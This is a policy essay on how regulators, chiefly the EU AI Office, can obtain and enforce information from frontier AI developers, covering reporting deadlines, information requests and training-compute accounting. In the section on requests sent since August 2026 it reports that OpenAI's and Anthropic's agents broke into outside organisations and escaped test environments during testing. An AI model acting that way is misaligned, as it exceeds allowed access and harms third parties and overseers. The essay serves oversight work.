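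Some researchers want regulators to hear about training runs earlier. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers describe current and upcoming runs to governments, including the model's design, its data and what the training rewards. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report some training activities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In Europe, the Code informs the AI Office of developers' plans indirectly, through two documents. A framework must estimate when the developer will build a model in a higher risk category than any it has now, and a Model Report must outline how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. Such forecasts are too vague to audit, but they can help a regulator decide how many specialists to hire.

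### Before internal use

Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it. It may write software, help build the next model, or have access to systems that no customer could reach. By this stage the weights exist, so evaluators can test what the model does. A regulator could still ask the developer to limit who uses the model and which systems it can reach, or to monitor it more closely. These measures are harder to impose after a month of use, because the model may have contributed to code and experiments across the company.

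The largest gap in the schedule is internal use before release. The Code requires a Model Report to describe how the developer has used the model, including in building or overseeing other models, but the report isn't due until release. California requires a developer to review risk assessments and safeguards as part of any decision to use a model extensively inside the company, but officials only see summaries of the assessments afterwards. If a model went into internal use the day after a quarterly summary, officials might not read about it for three months. A one-page notice when a model first goes to staff outside the team that trained it would close most of the gap and take little work.

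### Before release

By release, the developer should have the fullest evidence it will ever have without real users. A Model Report must include all test results relevant to systemic risk, explain how the developer tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An auditor can use the samples to check whether the scores reflect what the model did. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

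The timing weakens these requirements. A developer only has to provide the report by the day of release, so the AI Office may not be able to read it before customers have the model. If the developer uses the 15-day allowance, the interim report has to give the reasons for releasing the model and describe any material changes to the wider risks, but it does not have to include the test results or the description of the safeguards. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument without the supporting evidence for three weeks, and a company that releases models every few weeks could have another one ready by then.

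In California, a large developer must publish a transparency report on its website that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. No official has to read the report before the model is released.

How much a regulator can change after release depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model the same day, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Evidence about a model with published weights is therefore much more valuable before release than after. The deadlines in the table are nevertheless the same for both kinds of release.

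### After an incident

The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly may report well after the harm occurred and still meet the deadline.

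The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and how the developer has responded. Analysis of the cause can follow in later reports because an investigation may take weeks. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. If someone stole a model's weights but nobody was hurt, a signatory would have to tell the AI Office within five days. SB 53 counts the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the same company might not have to tell California. Yet officials could do the most before anyone is hurt, for example by warning hospitals or power companies before the thieves used the model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, argues that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents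 reaches the government.

Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Code requires signatories to report patterns of near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident. A regulator would learn more if developers reported the near misses themselves, because a near miss can expose a failing safeguard before anyone is hurt.

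### How the UK assesses a reactor design

Nuclear regulators have been asking for evidence in stages for much longer. In the UK, a company can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators to assess a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. This process, called generic design assessment, is voluntary, and the company pays the regulators' costs.

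The current process has three steps. In the first, the company and the regulators agree on the scope and timetable, and the regulators check that the company has the staff and documents it needs to continue. In the second, they look for fundamental problems that could rule the design out in Britain. In the third, they examine the detailed evidence, such as engineering calculations and test data. If the design passes, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation and the environmental regulators issue a similar statement. A builder still needs a site licence and permission to begin construction.

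The regulators grade their objections during the assessment. They send a query when they need clarification. They send an observation when they identify a possible shortfall, and the company must reply with a plan for resolving it. They raise an issue when a problem is serious enough to prevent acceptance.

In 2009, British regulators raised an issue about the EPR, a reactor designed by the French companies EDF and Areva. Its safety systems were so closely linked to the computers that ran the plant day to day that one fault might disable both. The companies agreed to add a simpler backup that did not depend on computers. Construction at Hinkley Point was still years away, so the change mostly meant redrawing plans. In Finland, where an EPR had been under construction since 2005, disputes over its control systems contributed to years of delay.

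The applicant bears most of the burden of unfinished evidence. In December 2011 the EPR received interim acceptance with 31 issues outstanding, and a rival design, Westinghouse's AP1000, received it with 51. EDF and Areva resolved the EPR's issues within a year. Westinghouse suspended work on the AP1000's issues because it had no British customer, and the design did not get final acceptance until March 2017.

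### How European regulators review a medicine

The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines has 210 days to give its opinion on a new drug, but it stops the clock whenever it is waiting for the company:

1. The agency checks that the application is complete. The clock does not start until it is.
2. Two teams, led by committee members from different countries, assess the evidence. By day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions, which identifies any major objections that would prevent approval.
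3. The clock stops while the company prepares its answers. It usually has three months and can ask for up to three more.
4. The clock restarts, and the committee assesses the answers. If problems remain on day 180, it sends a list of outstanding issues and usually stops the clock again, typically for a month or two.
5. The committee gives its opinion by day 210. The European Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine.

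A company that takes six months to answer the first list of questions and one month to answer the second will wait about 14 months for an opinion, half of that because of its own delays. It cannot sell the drug in the meantime, so it has a strong reason to send a complete application and answer quickly. The committee must raise its main questions together by day 120 rather than one at a time.

In an emergency, the committee can start its review before the application is complete. It began reviewing data on the BioNTech and Pfizer covid vaccine on 6 October 2020, received the formal application on 1 December and recommended approval on 21 December. The last stage took only three weeks because the committee had already read much of the evidence.

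### What AI regulators could borrow

Early objections should be at least as easy to act on in AI as in nuclear power. If a regulator asks for another test before training, the developer can easily add it to its plan, but the same request in release week could force it to postpone the launch. The AI Office already receives a notice and a framework early enough to raise such objections.

An incomplete file can delay a medicine's applicant because a company cannot sell a drug without approval. This is harder to arrange for frontier models, because neither the EU nor California requires a regulator's approval before release. An incomplete Model Report therefore takes up the AI Office's time while the developer is already earning money from the model. The office can refuse the extra 15 days to a developer it does not consider to be acting in good faith, or demand the missing material later, but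 the model may be on the market throughout.

The 210-day review used for medicines would be too long for AI models. It would outlast the commercial life of many models and delay harmless ones along with dangerous ones. A short review before release is more realistic. The Code already recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model. A developer could give the regulator its draft safety argument at the start of those four weeks, and the review would pause only if a required part of the file was missing or a major objection remained. The regulator would need a new legal power to hold back a release. It would also need enough specialists to read the file in four weeks, or the review would become a formality.

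### Freezing a model that keeps changing

In both older systems, the product under review is fixed. A reactor company fixes its design at an agreed reference point, and any later change goes through a formal procedure that grades its importance for safety. A medicine has a set formula. An AI developer, however, may keep training a model after evaluators have finished, and may change its instructions, filters or tools without changing the weights.

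The European Commission's AI Act guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run and include the same developer's later work on the model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer does not have to notify the Commission again for each new version, so the regulator relies on updated Model Reports to learn what has changed. If training never stops, even the first notification has no obvious due date. Erben and colleagues suggest making it due when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

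One remedy is to freeze the version that the auditor will assess. The developer stores a copy of the weights and computes its digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did. The auditor can later compare this fingerprint with that of the released model. The developer must also record the filters, tools and standing instructions, because the same weights can be safe with one set and dangerous with another. The freeze should allow an exception for urgent repairs, such as fixing a security flaw found during the assessment, provided the auditor tests the repaired version afterwards.

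Another remedy is a change log. The Code requires one for every update to a Model Report or framework, with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. That log covers changes to the documents, but an auditor would also want a log of changes to the model itself. A large company might make dozens of small changes a week, and someone would have to decide which ones deserve attention. If the developer decides, it can leave out changes it doesn't want examined, so an auditor should test a random sample of the changes the developer called minor.

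The law also has to define which changes are large enough to require a new submission. California lets each large developer describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. The developer knows its models best, but it benefits from setting a high threshold, and two companies could treat the same change differently.

The Code requires an update when a model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use have changed materially. This trigger tracks risk more closely, but the developer may have to run tests to find out whether it must report.

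For companies that modify someone else's model, the Commission's guidelines use a simpler test, whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. An auditor can check this against records if the original figure is known, but the test can miss dangerous changes. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes cases in which far smaller modifications quickly had a material effect on what a model could do.

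A developer could also make ten small updates, none substantial on its own, and end up with a very different model. The Code's six-monthly reports catch some of this drift. A stricter rule would require comparing each new version with the last one an auditor assessed, so that small changes add up until they trigger a new submission. The developer would have to keep the old version and run both through the same tests, which takes computing time and staff, but much less of both than a full assessment of every release.

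## Requesting information and enforcing deadlines

Scheduled filings cover the same topics for every developer, so they seldom resolve doubts about a particular training run. To resolve them, the auditor sends an information request, a written demand for specified documents or answers by a stated date. The developer may answer late, in part or not at all, and a court may later have to decide exactly what the request required, so it must be clear from the start.

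### Writing a request that can be enforced

Suppose the AI Office doubts the declaration of the developer with 25,000 chips, which reported 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP on the assumption that its chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak. The run lasted from 1 March to 28 June 2026. The office could ask about it in either of these ways:

| | Vague request | Precise request |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | "Your use of compute" | Whether the run achieved 30 per cent utilisation or more |
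| Records | "All relevant information" | The log of jobs run on the cluster, the training software's speed log, and the worksheet behind the 30 per cent figure |
| Format | Not stated | Original machine-readable files, with a note explaining each column |
| Period | "Recent" | 1 March to 28 June 2026 |
| Purpose | "Regulatory oversight" | To check the compute figure in the model's technical documentation |
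| Legal basis | "The AI Act" | Article 91, to assess compliance with Article 53, which requires that documentation |
| Date | "As soon as possible" | 22 February 2027 |

A developer could answer a vague request with a forty-page description of its data centres and claim to have complied. If the request instead specifies the job log for a 120-day period, anybody can check whether the log arrived, opens and covers all 120 days. Limiting each request to one issue also prevents a dispute about one record from delaying the answers to other questions.

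Stating the purpose of a request helps both sides. An engineer who knows why the office wants a file can suggest a more useful one, and the company can object to a demand unrelated to that purpose. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demands for information from HeidelbergCement and other cement makers in a competition case, because its description of the suspected infringement was too vague for the companies to judge whether the Commission needed the information.

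An auditor can only make precise requests for records it knows about. It can first send a short request for a list of the systems that record chip use and how long each one keeps its data. It should also ask the developer to stop deleting those records, because companies often overwrite detailed logs to save storage. Whistleblowers can also help, since an employee who knows the name of a missing file can save investigators weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers.

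### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before formally requesting information, but it is not required to.

*Article 91* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. Naming a format and keeping to one issue are good practice, but the article does not require them. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer stays responsible for what they send. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to request information for them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

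If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, but must state its purpose and reasons.

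The procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July sets out how far this access can go. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Evaluators can have as much access as any of the developer's own employees if that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed. Without one, a developer could grant access but prevent a proper test by, for example, limiting evaluators to ten questions an hour.

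The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might work out what they suspected and train the model to pass the same test next time. Without the logs, however, the developer loses a way to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password, and neither side can replay a disputed test. The Commission should therefore keep its own complete record.

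The Commission's power to interview staff is less clear than its power to obtain documents. Fortune reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. But Articles 91 and 92 do not mention interviews, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* links that power to inspections concerning certain AI systems, which are the products built on models. Auditors may therefore be unable to question the engineer who wrote a worksheet, so they have to request the worksheet and a written explanation of it.

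### How the European deadlines run

Neither article sets a standard reply period. The Commission chooses the period, taking account of the developer's right to be heard and the need for a quick investigation. The period starts on the first working day after the request arrives. If a request with a 14-day limit arrives on Friday 6 November 2026, the first day is Monday 9 November and the last would be Sunday 22 November. The EU's general rules on time limits move a weekend deadline to the next working day, so the developer has until Monday 23 November, 17 days after the request arrived.

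A developer that needs more time must request an extension before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission considers whether the reasons are well supported and whether a delay could harm the investigation. The regulation does not cap the length or number of extensions. This gives the Commission useful flexibility, but it must rely on its own judgement to resist repeated requests.

The European Commission's guidance says developers must send their documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so a developer that uploads a file late on the last evening risks missing the deadline. The Commission treats a file as not received if any part of it is unusable, if it contains malware, or if the Commission cannot verify its electronic signature. It must then promptly tell the sender and allow a reasonable time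 to fix the problem, so an honest mistake need not count as a refusal.

### The requests sent since August 2026

In May 2026, the Commission still depended on the companies' goodwill, as its enforcement powers did not take effect until 2 August. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

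The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so the date of 29 August given by Mondaq cannot be right. Some questions concerned security, evaluation by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, but in October Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told dpa (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several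 Chinese firms.

The AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information", which could mislead a reader who knows EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and must reply only if the Commission issues a formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for AI systems, but Article 91 makes none for models. The developer must supply the information, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so.

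Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had replied by early November. The AI Office nevertheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations. The office asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents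 were doing.

The follow-up came 74 days after the date Mätzler gives for the first requests. The August questions let the AI Office compare security practices across the industry, which is useful for a new regulator. But both companies had disclosed their incidents in July, so in August the office could also have sent them a separate request, with a shorter deadline, for a dated list of incidents. It might then have known by September how much was missing.

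Accounts of these exchanges disagree on some dates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the questions about the incidents in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying an October Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies to the latest questions arrived on 24 November, which would mean the companies took 18 days to reply. No other outlet has confirmed that date.

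Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. The Act has exemptions for research, and the models were in testing when they escaped. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This dispute need not be settled before the Commission requests information, because the Commission needs to know which models were involved, and whether customers were already using them, to decide whether an exemption applies.

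On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The AI Office may take some time to assess them. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, says that the Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself. Until those are ready, it will have to rely heavily on written answers.

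### The American plan for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a scheme that would have set the dates for follow-up questions in advance. A company would have had to report every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. Reports would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

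After receiving a report, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security would have sent the company questions about its training activities, the protection of its model weights and its safety test results. The company would have had to answer within 30 calendar days of receiving the questions, and to respond to any request for clarification within seven calendar days of that request.

The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry, and on the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then, and the quarterly reports never began. The seven-day limit for clarifications is still worth copying, because the staff who wrote the main answer will still be familiar with the material and should need days to clarify it, rather than another month. However, the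 limit would have bound only the company, and a regulator that wants quick clarification also has to read the answers quickly.

### How the US tax authority escalates

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has followed a fixed series of steps since 2014 when a large company does not answer a request. Examiners have to follow them, so the company knows what comes next and an examiner does not have to decide whether to risk a quarrel. Under the procedure as the IRS introduced it:

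1. The examiner discusses the issue with the company, shows it a draft request about that issue alone and tries to agree a date. If they cannot agree, the examiner sets one.
2. If the answer is late or incomplete, the examiner discusses the reason with the company within five business days and can grant an extension of up to 15 business days.
3. If the company misses the extended date, the IRS sends a delinquency notice, which normally allows no more than ten business days for a reply.
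4. A more senior IRS manager then sends a pre-summons letter, normally to someone more senior at the company. This usually allows another ten business days.
5. The IRS issues a summons, a legal order to produce the records.

If a company defies a summons, the government has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Under *United States v. Powell*, a 1964 Supreme Court case, the IRS must show that its investigation has a legitimate purpose, that the material may be relevant to that purpose, that it does not already have the material, and that it has followed the required steps. A request that named one issue and stated its purpose will already contain much of this proof.

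The hypothetical calendar below applies these limits to the precise request about the 25,000 chips. It assumes that there are no public holidays and that the regulator takes ten working days to prepare each warning letter and five to prepare the final order.

| Working day | Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February | The regulator sends the request |
| 15 | 22 February | The developer sends the job log for 90 of the 120 days, and no speed log |
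| 20 | 1 March | The regulator discusses the gaps with the developer and grants 15 more working days |
| 35 | 22 March | The extension ends and nothing more has arrived |
| 45 | 5 April | The regulator sends a delinquency notice |
| 55 | 19 April | The developer misses the deadline in the notice |
| 65 | 3 May | The regulator sends a final warning |
| 75 | 17 May | The developer misses the deadline in the warning |
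| 80 | 24 May | The regulator issues a compulsory order |

The process takes 80 working days, or 16 weeks. Checking and discussing the partial reply takes five working days and the extension adds 15, which together make up a quarter of the total. The regulator spends 25 working days preparing its own letters. If it drafted each letter in advance and sent it the day after a deadline passed, it could issue the order after 58 working days without giving the developer any less time.

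A company that releases a model every six weeks could release two more in those 16 weeks, so an AI regulator needs a faster process. The EU's first request is already binding, so if the answer is inadequate, the AI Office can move towards a fine or an evaluation of the model without first sending two warnings. One short reminder to a senior executive would still be sensible, since the missing log may be an oversight they can correct in an afternoon.

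### Signs of trouble

A reply can be very large and still not answer the question. If a developer responds to a request for three records with 400,000 documents, the records may be among them, but one person reading a document a minute would need more than three years of full-time work to get through them all. The regulator should ask the developer to identify the file that answers each question, and treat the reply as incomplete until it does. Poorly worded requests also cause this problem, because a cautious lawyer asked for "all relevant information" will send everything.

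Repeated requests for more time are harder to judge than a single one, which usually has an ordinary explanation, such as an engineer on leave or a log stored with a cloud provider. The developer should be able to hand over what it has finished and give a date for the rest. A developer that asks for another week on the day of every deadline, with a new reason each time and no documents, is probably stalling. Waiting is unlikely to save it from a European fine, because the Commission has five years to impose one and each new information request it sends restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

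A developer can also interpret a regulator's question too narrowly. It may leave failed attempts that had to be restarted out of the compute total for a training run, or count only events that harmed a customer as "incidents". Either answer could be accurate under the developer's own definition and still mislead the regulator. The request should define its important terms and ask the developer to list anything it left out because of a definition. If the developer's second reply reports less than its first, the regulator should ask which definition changed and who changed it.

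Lawyers may withhold documents under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, a 1981 case about an IRS summons, the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. Emailing a log of chip use to the legal department therefore does not make the log privileged. In EU competition investigations, the privilege does not extend to a company's in-house lawyers, and the Commission may well take the same position under the AI Act. A regulator can refuse a blanket claim of privilege and ask for a list that gives each document's date, author, recipients and subject, and the reason for withholding it.

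Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, so a developer must show them to the Commission, but it can ask the Commission to keep them confidential. The July regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document, supply a version with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each deletion. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

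### How short a deadline can be

Tight deadlines can produce worse answers. An engineer with two days to report a cluster's utilisation may copy the planned figure from an old spreadsheet instead of calculating what the run achieved. In the EU, a wrong answer can lead to a fine, so the company's lawyers will want time to check every number. The staff who understand the logs may also be repairing a security flaw that the regulator cares about more.

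Long deadlines can put the public at risk. A regulator investigating whether a model can escape its test environment should not wait a month for answers while customers use the model. If the danger is urgent, the regulator might reasonably ask for a telephone briefing the same day and the existing logs within 48 hours, and leave the analysis for later.

Most requests cover both existing records and explanations that somebody has to write, and the two should have separate deadlines. Copying 120 days of the job log might take a few working days, while reconstructing why the worksheet used 30 per cent could take three weeks. With separate deadlines, the auditor can start on the log while the developer writes the explanation. The developer should also have a short period to correct an honest mistake without penalty, as long as it marks the correction and keeps the original answer. Without this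 period, its lawyers have a reason to withhold every figure until they are certain of it.

A developer keeps its legal rights even when the regulator needs answers quickly. In *Orkem v Commission*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents but cannot force a company to give answers that admit an infringement. The AI Office could therefore ask which models had internet access on a given date, but asking OpenAI to explain why it broke the law would invite a challenge. Developers can also reasonably object to sending model weights or dangerous test results when the regulator could examine them on the company's own computers, because every extra copy could be stolen. A developer should raise this kind of objection within the first few days and offer the auditor another way to see the evidence. If it waits until the day the answer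 is due, the regulator has good reason to refuse more time.

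## Deciding what counts as training compute

An auditor who asks a developer for its training compute has to define the term, because the total depends on which operations the developer includes. A company may train several versions of a model and keep only one, have another model write part of the training data, and continue training after release. Two companies that did the same work could report totals that differ by half without either making an arithmetic mistake, and near a legal threshold, the accounting rules determine whether the law applies.

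The AI Act gives only general guidance on what to count. Under Recital 111, training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training on selected examples) and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models add some detail. The Commission has stated that it will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

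The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, proposes a narrow count in its *Issue Brief* of May 2024. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles that would count much more. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funded Casper and Bailey, so both proposals come from interested parties.

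### Estimating compute from the model's design

A developer that knows its model's size and the amount of training data can use the architecture method:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about four operations. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

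D has to count each token every time the model trains on it. In another of the Commission's examples, the model trained on a set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about ten trillion. A developer that used the size of the set as D would understate its compute by a factor of 164.

The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead contain groups of parameters called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Erben and colleagues advise developers to count only the active parameters in these mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the developer counts all the parameters, above both the European and American thresholds. It gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer counts only the active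 ones, below both thresholds.

The formula is also less accurate for long texts, because it omits the computation the model uses to compare each token with the others in the same text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed method, a difference of about 6 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts, so the gap could be much larger for a model trained mostly on them.

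The Commission's guidelines let a developer ignore this problem if the model's number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This test is too easy to pass, because a model with a billion parameters would pass it even with inputs of several billion tokens. The 2020 research paper that the guidelines cite for the formula uses the model's width instead of its number of parameters. The width is the number of values the model holds for each token, usually in the thousands.

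The formula can greatly undercount compute when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the work. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar, since the model writes many answers and the training software rewards the better ones.

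### Estimating compute from the chips

The hardware method is the one that gave 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP for the hypothetical developer with 25,000 chips:

C = n × t × R × U

Here n is the number of chips, t is the time they ran in seconds, R is each chip's peak rate in operations per second, and U is the utilisation achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

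A chip's peak rate depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each value. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If a developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but entered the 16-bit peak in the formula, it would report about half the true total.

Chip records also mix different kinds of work. If a developer trains one model and runs another on the same chips, the records may not show how much compute each one used. They omit work done on other companies' hardware, such as when a developer pays to have an outside model write training examples.

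Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission lets a developer choose any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so a developer near the threshold has some room to choose the more convenient result. If the methods gave 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, the developer could report the lower figure, provided it honestly believed that estimate was accurate enough. Erben and colleagues would require developers to use both methods and report the geometric mean of the results (the square root of their product), which is about 9.5 × 10^24 in this example.

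The 30 per cent margin is generous, but the estimate from the developer with 25,000 chips would still fall just outside it. That developer declared 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true total was a third higher.

### What each set of rules includes

The most technical dispute is whether to count recomputation. Training software stores intermediate results from the forward pass for the backward pass, but it can save memory by discarding them and calculating them again. Recalculating all of them repeats the forward pass, which raises the work for each parameter and token from six operations to eight. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the extra operations because they do not make the model more capable, and the Commission also excludes them. Casper and colleagues object because the chips did perform the work.

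The narrower rule seems better because, without it, two developers that trained identical models on identical data could report totals a third apart just because one had less memory. Under this rule, a developer that uses the hardware method has to subtract the repeated work or measure utilisation in a way that excludes it.

The case for counting discarded runs is stronger. If a developer trains five versions and releases the best, Casper and colleagues would count the other four because they helped the developer choose. The Forum would not, because the final model does not explicitly contain information from the abandoned versions. The Commission excludes work, such as exploratory research, that improved the model only through what people learned. Interruptions caused by broken chips matter much less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation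 by only about 1 per cent when Meta trained Llama 3.

Under the Commission's fairly strict rule for synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. This exception could give developers an incentive to publish their synthetic data shortly before training.

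Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public data set whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. A developer using that data could not calculate how much compute went into making it.

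In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but Casper and colleagues would count it unless another developer had made the teacher freely available. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

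DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model that helped to improve V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so adding R1's full cost to V3's would count the same pre-training twice. A rule that includes teacher models therefore also has to count shared training only once.

Merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models into one, raises a similar problem. Under the Commission's rule, merging ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train would give a total of 10^26. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled this way, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could use this approach to hide compute.

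| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and discarded runs | Leave out if they contributed only through lessons people learned | Leave out discarded versions | Count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples, unless the data is public | No rule | Count, but exempt free, open data from others |
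| Training the teacher for distillation | Leave out | No specific rule | Count, but exempt free, open models from others |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count, but leave out the training of reward models | No specific rule; report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months | Count, except work done only to reduce risks to society |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Separate test: more than a third of the original compute | No rule | No firm rule; a separate threshold is one option |
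| Merged models | Count the training of all the combined weights | Count everything if the developer trains the combined model further | No specific rule, but the general principle is to count all work |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally | No rule |
| Safety tests | Leave out purely diagnostic tests | No rule | Leave out if they do not improve capabilities |
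| Permitted inaccuracy | 30 per cent of the reported figure | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent | Reasonable estimates, with an itemised explanation |

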